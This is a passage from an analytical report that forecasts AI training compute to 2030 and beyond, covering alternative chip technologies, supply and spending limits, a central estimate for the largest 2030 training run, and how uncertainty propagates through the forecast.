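In most neuromorphic chips, artificial neurons send each other short pulses, called spikes, and use very little energy when they aren't sending any. Each neuron's memory sits beside it. Intel's Hala Point system has 1.15 billion neurons on 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). China's Darwin Monkey simulates billions of neurons, according to Pereira's *China Builds World’s Largest Neuromorphic Supercomputer* (2025). Neuron counts don't convert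 into FLOP, so they don't help forecast training compute.

Results on language models are more useful. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adapts a model with 370 million parameters, which avoids matrix multiplication, to run on the Loihi 2 chip. Its preliminary results suggest up to three times the throughput of ordinary language models on an edge GPU, for half the energy. Edge GPUs are small chips for devices such as robots, so they are much easier to outperform than a Rubin.

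These chips are poorly suited to training. The standard training method depends on measuring how tiny changes to weights affect the output, but a neuron either spikes or doesn't, so such a change often has no effect. Storing weights beside the neurons also saves less in training, because GPUs spend less of their time waiting for memory there. Engineers at imec, a Belgian research centre, found their first neuromorphic chips efficient but limited in what they could do, and now combine them with more flexible circuits (IO+'s *The future of computing will not be solved by a faster chip* (2026)).

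### Reversible, thermodynamic and quantum computers

Ordinary chips turn the energy of each switching operation into heat. Reversible computers avoid erasing information and recover much of the energy by raising and lowering voltages slowly. Charging a wire with resistance *R* and capacitance *C* abruptly wastes ½*CV*², while charging it gradually over a time *T* wastes about (*RC* ÷ *T*) × *CV*². A charging time of 20*RC* therefore cuts the loss to a tenth, but the circuit runs much more slowly, so a developer needs more chips for the same work. This is not worthwhile while chips cost far more than the electricity they use. Vaire Computing, a start-up, reported in 2025 that a test chip had recovered some energy in small circuits, which is far short of what training a network would require.

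Thermodynamic computers use the random jitter that heat causes in small components. Engineers would link the components so that some combinations of states are more likely than others, then let the system settle and read a random sample from it. Image generators also turn random noise into structured samples, and *Generative thermodynamic computing* (2025) describes how a physical device could do the same.

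Most results for thermodynamic computers so far are simulations. In *The thermodynamic freedom of a thermodynamic computer*, Whitelam (2026) simulated one that matched a simple neural network on a standard classification task. *Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent* (2025) estimates an energy saving of more than a factor of 10 million for another simple example. A real machine would also use energy for control, reading and memory, which could easily cancel most of that saving. The field still lacks a full theory of the resources such computations require, according to *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026).

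Quantum computers store information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1, and use interference to make right answers more likely than wrong ones. This gives huge speedups on a few kinds of problem. In October 2025, Google reported that its 105-qubit Willow chip ran one physics calculation about 13,000 times as fast as a leading supercomputer could. But no known quantum algorithm would clearly speed up language model training. Qubits also make frequent errors, and loading data is slow. At one number per microsecond, loading a trillion parameters once would take more than 11 days.

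| Hardware | Most relevant demonstration | Trained a model? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photonic | Ran a 70-billion-parameter language model | Yes, 1.07 billion parameters with GPUs doing most of the work | Conversion and memory |
| Analog in-memory | Ran an image network with 11 million weights | 123 million parameters, in simulation | Noise and imprecise weight changes |
| Neuromorphic | 370-million-parameter language model, preliminary results | Not at a useful scale | Poor fit with standard training |
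| Reversible | Energy recovery in small test circuits | No | Slow circuits |
| Thermodynamic | Simple classification, in simulation | Small simulated models | Little working hardware |
| Quantum | One physics calculation on a 105-qubit chip | No large model | Errors, and no suitable algorithm |

### The part that stays the same price

Most of these machines speed up matrix multiplication and leave everything else to digital chips. The saving on the whole job follows Amdahl's law:

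**total gain = 1 ÷ ((1 − share) + share ÷ factor)**

Here the share is the part of the cost that the new hardware affects, and the factor is how much cheaper it makes that part. If matrix multiplication is 80% of the cost and becomes 100 times cheaper, the gain is:

1 ÷ (0.20 + 0.80 ÷ 100) = 1 ÷ 0.208 ≈ 4.8

| Share of cost affected | 10 times cheaper | 100 times cheaper | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
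| 53% | 1.9× | 2.1× | 2.1× |
| 61% | 2.2× | 2.5× | 2.6× |
| 80% | 3.6× | 4.8× | 5.0× |
| 95% | 6.9× | 17× | 20× |

The 53% figure is two-thirds of 80%, which fits analog training with digital weight corrections. The 61% figure is the share of running time that Ivanov and colleagues measured for a transformer layer on older Nvidia chips. In every row but the last, going from 10 to 100 times cheaper makes less difference than it sounds, so the share deserves more of a forecaster's attention than the factor a company advertises.

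The share also has to be in the same units as the forecast, so for a budget it is a share of dollars. If a photonic chip needs as much memory and networking per operation as a GPU, most of the cost stays the same, however little energy its light uses.

At the growth rates assumed so far, the price-performance of digital chips would roughly triple by 2033. If matrix multiplication is 80% of the cost, hardware that does it 10 times as cheaply as today's digital chips would have a 3.6-fold advantage in overall price-performance now, but only a 2.3-fold advantage by 2033. If the hardware did it 100 times as cheaply, the advantage would fall only from 4.8-fold to 4.5-fold.

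### How long a switch takes

*Transformative AI and Compute*, an analysis of how to forecast AI compute, assumes that the whole field will move to a new kind of hardware once it is cheaper and more efficient. The adoption of GPUs and TPUs suggests that such a move takes years and may remain incomplete.

GPUs were already mass-produced for video games when Nvidia released its CUDA programming system in 2007, which made them practical for general calculation. Researchers began using them for neural networks soon afterwards, but most of the field switched only after the image-recognition network AlexNet won a major competition by a wide margin in 2012, five years after CUDA's release.

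Google started designing the TPU in 2013 and had it working in data centres by 2015. The first version could only run models, and a version that could train them followed in 2017, four years after the project began. TPUs took another eight years to reach 18% of the world's AI computing capacity, even though they are conventional digital chips and Google is one of the world's richest companies.

Hardware based on new physics will probably take longer, because manufacturers have to learn to make the parts and programmers have to write new software. Companies' own dates are more optimistic. Q.ANT plans commercial systems with its newest processor for the second half of 2027 (ServerNews' *Фотонные сопроцессоры Q.ANT NPU Gen 2+ ускорят работу ИИ*). Neurophos doesn't expect full production before mid-2028, with first shipments in the thousands, according to TechRadar's *This startup, backed by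 Bill Gates, is looking to transform computing*. Both companies target inference. For training, three to eight years is a reasonable estimate of the time from a convincing demonstration to volume production.

### Adding it to a forecast

A forecaster can estimate the effect on the average dollar of chip spending in five steps:

1. Estimate the probability that the hardware will train large models at a competitive cost by some date.
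2. Add the years from that demonstration to volume production. If the result falls after the forecast's end date, the contribution is zero.
3. Calculate the total gain from the share and the factor, compared with the digital chips on sale at that time.
4. Estimate what fraction of chip spending will have moved to the new hardware by the end date.
5. Combine them: **expected gain = 1 + probability × fraction of spending × (total gain − 1)**

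The inputs below are judgements for 2035, covering all the kinds of hardware together.

| Input | Central | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of competitive training by 2029 | 10% | 25% |
| Years to volume production | 4 (2033) | 3 (2032) |
| Share of cost affected | 80% | 80% |
| Factor, against digital chips of that time | 10 | 100 |
| Total gain | 3.6× | 4.8× |
| Fraction of spending in 2035 | 10% | 40% |
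| Average gain if it works | 1.26× | 2.5× |
| Expected gain | 1.03× | 1.4× |

The central case adds about 0.3% a year to price-performance between 2026 and 2035, and the optimistic case adds about 3.6%. Both are far below the missing 13% a year. In both cases, the contribution for 2030 is zero.

However, the actual gain will almost certainly not be the expected 1.03. Most likely the new hardware will add nothing to training. If it does work, a developer that moves all its spending to it will get the full 3.6-fold gain, as Google could when it moved to TPUs. A forecast of the largest training run in 2035 should therefore include this as a separate scenario with a probability of a few per cent, because even in the central case only a tenth of spending has moved.

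### Will it arrive before 2035?

Several trends support a more optimistic view of alternative hardware. The move to shorter number formats suits photonic hardware and analog memory, which work best at low precision. Slower progress in digital chips also gives the alternatives more time. A tenfold lead over digital chips lasts about seven years if those chips improve by 37% a year, and about twelve if they improve by 21%. Reinforcement learning makes inference a larger part of training, and a photonic server could take over that part even if it cannot update a model's weights. AI systems that speed up research might also shorten the time from laboratory to mass production, which would make the GPU and TPU poor precedents for how long that takes.

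The case against photonic hardware is mainly that it has barely been used for training. In the one large optical demonstration, training took ten times as long with the optics as without them. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that low precision will not be enough for the step that corrects the weights. The first products will also be a very small part of the market. If Neurophos shipped 5,000 chips and each matched ten Rubin GPUs, as the company projects, they would equal 50,000 Rubins, about 25% of the number Nvidia sold in Rubin's first quarter. If photonic inference succeeded in 2028 and then followed the TPU's schedule, a training version would arrive in 2030 and would still have well under a fifth of the market in 2035.

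The second case is stronger for now, so the central probability is only 10%. A fairly modest experiment could justify raising it to perhaps 40%. A team would need to train a transformer with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens and reach the same accuracy as on GPUs, using less money or energy with conversion, memory and control included. The results would have to be measured independently. Such a run takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in three and a half days. If a large AI developer then ordered tens of thousands of the chips for training, the probability should be higher still. If no one has achieved the training result by the end of 2029, or if the products due in 2027 and 2028 slip by two years, the scenario can be left out of forecasts to 2035.

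## Turning chip trends into a forecast of training compute

Forecasting training compute from a chip trend also requires estimates of how much developers spend, how long they train a model and how many of their chips they use for it. Forecasters can start from either spending or the supply of chips. The two calculations go wrong for different reasons, so both are worth doing.

### Starting from money or from silicon

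The money version is the basic sum used so far:

**training compute = dollars of hardware × price-performance × seconds of training × utilisation**

The supply version starts from how much silicon factories turn into AI chips:

**training compute = silicon area × speed per unit of area × share used by one run × seconds of training × utilisation**

A forecast based on spending can't account for a chip shortage, because it assumes that the next dollar will buy chips at the trend price. Hourly GPU rental prices rose about 30% in early 2026, probably because OpenAI and Anthropic were competing for capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A forecast based on spending also mixes engineering progress with changes in Nvidia's profit margin.

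The supply version avoids both problems, but it leaves out whether anyone will pay for the chips or find the electricity to run them. It also needs an estimate of one developer's share of world output, which also depends on money. In a discussion of Vladimir Nesov's article *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), one commenter expected speed per area to grow by a factor of 1.35 a year, chip production by 1.65 and the share used by one run by 1.5. Multiplied together, these give growth in training compute by a factor of about 3.3 a year for the next three years. But a share can't keep growing by half every year, so a forecaster has to decide when that growth will stop.

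### How fast training compute has grown

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. The largest run with a public estimate is xAI's Grok 4 from 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers of newer models have published little that would allow an estimate.

To explain the growth in training compute, Epoch AI fitted separate trends to the number of chips, the speed of each chip and the length of the training run. It used models from 2018 onwards that were among the ten largest when they came out. Total training compute for these models grew by a factor of 4.2 a year.

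| Cause | Yearly factor | 80% interval | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69 | 1.50–1.91 | 40% |
| Faster chips | 1.41 | 1.36–1.48 | 27% |
| Longer runs | 1.53 | 1.37–1.71 | 33% |

The shares are calculated using logarithms, as in the split of Huang's law. The 27% slightly overstates what better chips contributed, because the second row measures speed per chip and chips also became more expensive, so some of the gain came from extra spending.

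The third row, growth in run length, will probably shrink first. A developer who commits to a very long run gives up the better chips and training methods available to one who starts later. Epoch AI calculates from the rates at which both improve that runs longer than about 8.6 months are not worthwhile (90% interval 6.1 to 14.2 months). Run length has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, and at that rate it will reach the limit around May 2027 (interval August 2025 to September 2029). If runs stop getting longer, the other two rows multiply to growth of only 2.4 times a year.

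The supply of chips is growing at about the same pace. The computing capacity of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023, when the H100 arrived just after ChatGPT. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for Rubin. If sales keep growing at that 2.5-fold rate, the compute used in training runs can grow fivefold a year only if the runs take a larger share of the world's chips each year or last longer.

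### What the leading developers have and how they use it

OpenAI is the only leading developer to have published its total power capacity, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures to about 100,000, 390,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, so OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled each year. The estimates for other developers are less certain, especially for Google and Meta, which use many of their chips for other work.

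| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The world had roughly 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the time, so OpenAI used 10–15% of them. It reportedly spent $16 billion on computing in 2025 and has committed to about $50 billion for 2026.

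Only a small part of a developer's computing goes to the final training run of any one model. OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 to serve users and the other half for research and development. In 2024, most of its research and development computing went to experiments and smaller runs. If that was still true in 2025, all of OpenAI's final runs together used less than a quarter of its computing that year. A single run can occupy a larger share of the chips while it lasts than its share of the year's computing. For example, a run that uses 20% of a developer's chips for 150 days takes about 8% of the year's computing.

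Demand from users may push that share down. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) puts growth in the world's capacity to run a fixed model at 3.4-fold a year, and growth in the number of tokens that Google and other providers process at about tenfold. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because part of the tenfold growth comes from smaller, cheaper models. Still, a developer without enough chips to serve paying customers has a good reason to use fewer for training.

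The leading developers' share of world capacity can't rise for long either. If OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20% and quadruple their computing power each year while the world's total triples, Epoch AI calculates that their share will double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the whole industry. To sustain fourfold growth, worldwide spending on AI data centres would have to more than double every year, from nearly $1 trillion in 2026.

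### Memory, packaging and power

Processor dies, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and the packaging that joins them have limited chip production so far. TSMC does most of this packaging with a process called CoWoS. According to the estimates that Epoch AI uses, CoWoS capacity grew from about 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 35,000–40,000 at the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. In 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM, but only about 12% of its advanced processor wafers.

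As factories expanded, the tightest constraint shifted from packaging in late 2024 and early 2025 to HBM later in 2025. All three HBM makers have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027 (*Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, 2026). Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, the largest supplier. The four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

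Processor wafers have been easier to get because AI chip designers can outbid phone makers for existing capacity. This will help less as AI takes a larger share of the total. When AI uses 12% of advanced wafers, its use can grow at most eightfold without new factories, which is a reason not to extrapolate the growth in chip production too far.

Electricity is the other physical limit. The computing capacity of the largest single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Announced projects imply slower growth, with a doubling about every ten months. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 was due to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, and Meta's Hyperion, the largest project on Epoch AI's list, is due to reach 3.7 million in January 2028. Growth could be faster than this, because companies may not yet have announced every site that will open by then.

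The cost of power matters less than the time needed to build the supply. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that building and running gas power stations for a cluster would cost about 40% as much as its GPUs by 2030, which a developer could afford. Gas and solar plants take under two years to build, but new transmission lines take about ten, and power plants in the US have recently waited about five years for a connection to the grid. Developers can avoid some of these delays by generating power on site or splitting a run between several locations. The locations would need fast links to exchange corrections to the model after every batch of training data, but Epoch AI concluded that these links would be much easier to provide than the electricity.

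### Longer lead times

Larger projects take longer to plan and build. Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a developer's computing stock adds about a year between planning a project and getting results from it. The estimate comes from what a developer needs at each level of investment:

| Investment in computing | Main task | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting GPUs | Almost none |
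| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying GPUs | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data centre and power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new chip factory | 4–5 years |

Edelman argues that investors won't risk hundreds of billions of dollars at once. They will pay for one step, wait to see what the resulting product earns, and then decide on the next. The longer each step takes, the more slowly spending can grow.

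The size of the effect depends on how the delays add up. In mid-2025 OpenAI had about $15 billion of computing hardware. At its growth rate of 2.2-fold a year, that stock would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but Edelman's projection moves the date to around 2035. Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion is a 67-fold increase, or 1.8 tenfold steps, so a delay of one year per step would add only about two years. A date of 2035 requires delays to accumulate from one round of investment to the next.

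Edelman raises several objections to the argument. Investors may not need to wait for a finished product if tests of AI models become better at predicting what they will earn. Developers can also apply for permits before they have the money, and xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days instead of the usual one to two years. The delay per tenfold increase might therefore be only about half as long. Lead times also limit a developer's total stock of chips, so training compute can keep growing quickly for a year or two if developers use a larger share of that stock for their largest run.

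OpenAI's spending has not slowed so far, since $50 billion in 2026 is about three times the 2025 figure. But much of that money pays for sites that companies began planning in 2024 and 2025. If spending triples every year, it takes 2.1 years to grow tenfold. Adding one year makes that 3.1 years, which lowers growth to about 2.1-fold a year. Edelman's estimate is a good reason to expect spending to grow more slowly, but not to expect growth to stop.

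### If spending stops growing

Nesov extrapolates the cost of the largest training systems to estimate when they will become unaffordable. A system of 100,000 H100s in 2024 cost $4–5 billion, including buildings and power. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, planned for 2026 with 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips, would cost $22–28 billion. If costs kept growing at that rate, about 2.35-fold a year, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considers $140 billion borderline plausible and $770 billion unlikely unless AI has become enormously profitable by then.

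The speed of these systems grew about 3.55-fold a year between 2022 and 2026. Once spending stops growing, further growth can come only from better price-performance, which Nesov estimates improves 1.4-fold a year. Computing power would grow about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028, but the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

At the 21% a year assumed here for chips up to 2030, the slowdown would be even sharper, and a 2,000-fold increase would take 40 years (ln 2,000 ÷ ln 1.21). Lower profit margins could shorten this, but only once. Nesov estimates that eliminating all the avoidable margin would cut the cost of a system by about 60%, equivalent to less than three years of growth at 1.4 times a year.

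The commenter who prefers the supply version expects a smaller slowdown. In that forecast, chip production grows by a factor of 1.3 a year and speed per area by 1.2, or 1.56 together. This requires buyers for 30% more silicon each year, so it drops the assumption of flat spending. Spending on a successful technology rarely stays flat for decades, and even 10% growth a year would raise Nesov's growth factor from 1.4 to 1.54. Nesov's argument is therefore stronger for the few years after a funding peak than for the path to 2050. It also shows how much recent growth has depended on money, since chips supplied only about a quarter of the growth factor of 3.55 on a logarithmic scale.

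There are signs that money is becoming harder to find. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Any further growth would then depend on borrowing or savings. 24/7 Wall St. also reported that the PHLX index of chip-company shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026.

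Falling share prices are not a reliable guide to spending in 2030. Nvidia's data-centre revenue more than doubled over the year to October 2026, and companies had ordered much of that hardware long before. But OpenAI and Anthropic rely on outside investors, who may invest less after losing money. It is therefore sensible to widen the range for spending, mainly downwards, and keep the central estimate until companies cancel orders or cut their budgets.

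### Epoch AI's projection for 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI asked whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030, which would lead to runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. It estimated the largest run that each of four limits would allow:

| Limit | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power, single site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power, several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
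| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays in passing data through the chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which needed 27 megawatts for training. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times as large. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, the use of 8-bit numbers to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the larger run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama 3.1 405B, or about 6 gigawatts.

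Epoch AI's central estimate was that chip supply could support a training run using the equivalent of 100 million H100s, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP was likely to be feasible and that power would be the first limit reached. It left open whether anyone would pay for such a run.

Most of Epoch AI's assumptions about physical inputs now look cautious. It expected chip production to grow by 30–100% a year, in line with packaging capacity, which TSMC planned to expand by 60% a year. Packaging capacity grew by nearly 90% in 2025, close to the top of that range. Epoch AI also thought single sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts were likely by 2030. Amazon's data centre for Anthropic in Indiana had already reached about 1.1 gigawatts in 2026, at a capital cost of $35 billion. The energy efficiency of chips has also improved slightly faster than the 28% a year that Epoch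 AI assumed.

Epoch AI's assumption about the share of computing that goes to one run now looks too high. It assumed that the leading company would have 33% of US AI power capacity and put 80% of that into a single run, or 26% of the US total. OpenAI had 10–15% of the world's operating capacity at the end of 2025, and half of that was serving users. If a run takes 20% of its developer's chips, its share of the world total is only 2–3%. The errors in the inputs work in opposite directions, so 2 × 10²⁹ still looks feasible, but a developer would have to stop much of its other work to reach it early.

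Later forecasts used similar trends. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected that the leading system in June 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and need 9 gigawatts of power. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projected that the largest models of 2030 would need 1,000 times the compute of the largest at the time of writing, and investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. Both projections assume that the trends continue, and neither allows for the leading developers running out of money or of room to increase their share.

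### A central forecast for 2030

This forecast covers the largest single training run of 2030, including reinforcement learning, on chips bought mainly in 2029. The ranges are rough 90% intervals based on judgement.

| Input | Central | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developer's yearly spending on computing | $250 billion | $80–600 billion | $50 billion in 2026, growing 50% a year |
| Hardware in use per dollar of yearly spending | $2.50 | $2–3 | OpenAI's 2025 bill and Rubin's price |
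| Share of those chips used for the run | 20% | 8–40% | OpenAI's use of its computing |
| 8-bit FLOP/s per dollar | 3.1 × 10¹¹ | 2.3–4.2 × 10¹¹ | Rubin, improving 21% a year for three years |
| Length of run | 150 days | 90–270 days | Below the 9-month limit |
| Utilisation | 25% | 17–35% | 30%, less a sixth for slower growth in memory bandwidth |

The first input is spending growth, which is assumed to fall from about threefold in 2026 to an average of 1.5-fold because of lead times, the shortage of HBM and the difficulty of raising money. The second is the ratio of hardware cost to yearly rent. OpenAI paid $16 billion in 2025 to rent an average of roughly 1.25 gigawatts of computing capacity, or about $13 billion per gigawatt. Rubin systems cost about $40 billion per gigawatt, so each dollar of yearly rent corresponds to about $3 of hardware, or $2.40 after the 30% rise in rental prices.

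The developer therefore has about $625 billion of hardware and uses $125 billion of it for the run:

1.25 × 10¹¹ × 3.1 × 10¹¹ × 1.30 × 10⁷ × 0.25 ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP

The supply version requires an estimate of the world's output of AI chips. In 2025, 12% of advanced wafers was about 400,000 wafers. At 60 large dies per wafer, that is about 19,000 square metres of silicon. Chips sold that year added about 13 million H100-equivalents, or 1.3 trillion 8-bit FLOP/s per square millimetre of that silicon. A working Blackwell die performs 3.1 trillion per square millimetre. Defects, unfinished stock and slower designs probably account for most of the difference.

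The table assumes that the area grows 50% a year, between the 45% and 60% that industry sources have forecast for HBM. Speed per area rises 2.5-fold by 2027, less than Rubin's 3.5-fold gain because other chips will improve less. After 2027, speed per area grows about 15% a year from better manufacturing and design.

| Year | Silicon (thousand m²) | Trillion FLOP/s per mm² | H100-equivalents produced |
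|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 19 | 1.3 | 13 million |
| 2026 | 29 | 2.1 | 30 million |
| 2027 | 43 | 3.3 | 72 million |
| 2028 | 65 | 3.8 | 124 million |
| 2029 | 97 | 4.4 | 216 million |

With the 20 million sold by the end of 2025, the world would have about 460 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2030 (a range of 250–800 million). Suppose the leading developer has 20% of them (10–35%) and again uses 20% of its chips for the run. That gives 18 million H100-equivalents, each with a peak of 1.98 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s:

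1.84 × 10⁷ × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 1.30 × 10⁷ × 0.25 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

The two answers agree more closely than their inputs justify. Both use the same figures for the share of the developer's chips used in the run, the length of the run and chip utilisation, so comparing them tests only the estimated size of the developer's fleet. If the developer had 15% of the world's chips instead of 20%, the second answer would fall to 0.9 × 10²⁹. The agreement does mean that the spending forecast doesn't require more chips than factories are likely to make.

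Each version can also be checked against limits it leaves out, such as spending and wafer supply. At the assumed prices, buying the 2029 output would cost about $1.4 trillion, excluding buildings and power. That is well above total AI capital spending in 2026, which was approaching $1 trillion a year with buildings included. The same output would use about 2 million advanced wafers. If total production of these wafers grows 15% a year, AI would use about a third of it, compared with 12% in 2025, so processor wafers could well become the next bottleneck.

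The run would need about 3.6 gigawatts, assuming that speed per watt improves 15% a year after Rubin. Epoch AI and the electricity research institute EPRI forecast that the largest run of 2030 would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts, but they assumed that training compute would keep growing four- to fivefold a year. Hyperion's planned capacity for 2028 is about a fifth of what the run requires, so the developer would need either a much larger site or several sites working together.

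A reasonable central forecast for 2030 is therefore 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 240 times Grok 4. We can check the method by applying the same share, run length and utilisation to OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. This gives about 2.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a run in 2026, 4.5 times Grok 4, which fits the past trend of fivefold growth a year. Growth from there to the 2030 forecast averages about 2.7-fold a year.

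A good part of that growth comes from Rubin's unusually large jump in 8-bit speed, which has already happened but has hardly affected training runs yet. If developers instead trained in 16-bit numbers at 35% utilisation, the spending-based forecast would be only 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If the leading developer's spending stayed at $50 billion a year, an 8-bit run would reach 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, still about 11 times the 2026 figure.

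## Calculating how uncertainty about chips spreads through the forecast

The central forecast for 2030, 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, is the product of six uncertain inputs. Their uncertainties determine how wide the forecast's range should be and how much of that width comes from chips.

### Turning multiplication into addition

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. If better chips multiply training compute by *c* each year and higher spending multiplies it by *s*, then after *T* years:

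**ln(growth in compute) = T × (ln c + ln s)**

An error in a yearly growth rate therefore compounds. A forecaster whose yearly factor for chips is 10% too high will overestimate compute by 10% after one year and 46% after four. After ten years, the forecast will be 2.6 times the correct value.

Variance, the square of the standard deviation, is the convenient measure of uncertainty here because the variances of independent quantities add. If an input follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, its 90% interval is 3.29 standard deviations wide, so:

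**standard deviation = ln(top of interval ÷ bottom of interval) ÷ 3.29**

The variance of the whole forecast is then:

**variance of ln(compute) = T² × (V_chips + V_spending + 2 × covariance) + T × V_noise + V_one-off**

V_chips and V_spending are the variances of the logarithms of the yearly growth factors. The covariance measures how much the two rates move together, and is zero if they are independent. V_noise covers yearly variation around the average rate, which partly cancels out, so this term grows only in proportion to *T*. V_one-off covers inputs that enter the sum once, such as utilisation.

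The inputs in this example are illustrative, and the two rates are independent:

| Input | Yearly growth factor (90% interval) | Standard deviation of its logarithm | Variance | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.25–1.60 | 0.075 | 0.0056 | 8% |
| Spending | 1.3–3.0 | 0.254 | 0.0646 | 92% |

With these inputs, compute grows about 61-fold in four years, with a 90% interval from 11-fold to about 350-fold, a factor of 5.7 in each direction. Knowing the exact rate of chip improvement would reduce that factor only to 5.3.

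But if spending is nearly flat, with a standard deviation of only 0.05 a year, chips account for 69% of the variance (0.0056 ÷ 0.0081). The four-year interval extends a factor of 1.8 in each direction, and learning the exact chip rate would cut this to 1.4. Uncertainty about chips therefore matters most in the slowdown that Nesov describes, when developers can no longer raise their budgets.

Yearly noise matters mainly in short forecasts. If its standard deviation is 0.1, it adds 0.01 to the variance in the first year, more than the 0.0056 from uncertainty about the chip rate. After ten years, the noise has added 0.10, while uncertainty about the chip rate has added 0.56.

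### The range around the 2030 forecast

The same method works for the 2030 forecast. Its inputs describe the situation in 2030 directly, so they all count as one-off terms.

| Input | 90% interval | Variance | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending on computing | $80–600 billion | 0.375 | 46% |
| Hardware per dollar of yearly spending | $2–3 | 0.015 | 2% |
| Share of chips used for the run | 8–40% | 0.239 | 29% |
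| 8-bit FLOP/s per dollar | 2.3–4.2 × 10¹¹ | 0.034 | 4% |
| Length of run | 90–270 days | 0.112 | 14% |
| Utilisation | 17–35% | 0.048 | 6% |
| Total | | 0.823 | |

The standard deviation is √0.823 ≈ 0.91, so the 90% interval extends a factor of about 4.4 in each direction, from roughly 3 × 10²⁸ to 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Uncertainty about price-performance contributes only 4% of the variance, much less than uncertainty about the share of its chips that a developer uses for one run.

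However, the table assumes that developers will train in 8-bit numbers. If they used 16-bit numbers, the forecast would be about a third as large. A 10% chance of this adds 0.10 × 0.90 × (ln 3)² ≈ 0.11 to the variance, which raises the share of the variance due to chips from 4% to about 15%. For a forecast this near-term, the number format is a bigger source of uncertainty than the trend in price-performance.

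### From amounts to dates

Forecasters often want to know when compute will reach a certain level:

**years needed = ln(required growth) ÷ (ln c + ln s)**

If spending is flat, a thousandfold increase in training compute takes 26 years when chips improve 1.3-fold a year, 21 years at 1.4-fold and 17 years at 1.5-fold. If spending doubles every year, it takes 7.2, 6.7 and 6.3 years. Uncertainty about chip improvement therefore changes the forecast by about nine years when spending is flat, but by less than one year when spending doubles annually.

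An error in compute can also be expressed in years. Compute grows about 2.7-fold a year in the central forecast, so a 4.4-fold error equals about a year and a half of growth (ln 4.4 ÷ ln 2.7). The same error could mean a longer delay if growth slows after 2030.

### Forecasting as a random walk

The ranges so far are based on judgement. Farmer and Lafond (2015) instead calculate ranges from past data in *How predictable is technological progress?*. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, in which each year's value is the previous year's value plus an average change (the drift) and a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so if the cost is higher than expected one year, the next forecast starts from that cost and doesn't assume a return to the old trend line.

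Their formula for the expected squared error in the logarithm is:

**expected squared error = K² × (m − 1) ÷ (m − 3) × (τ + τ² ÷ m)**

Here *K* is the standard deviation of the yearly changes, *m* is the number of past changes in the data and τ is the number of years ahead. The τ term comes from future shocks, and the τ² ÷ *m* term comes from error in the estimated drift. The fraction before the bracket accounts for uncertainty in estimating *K* from limited data.

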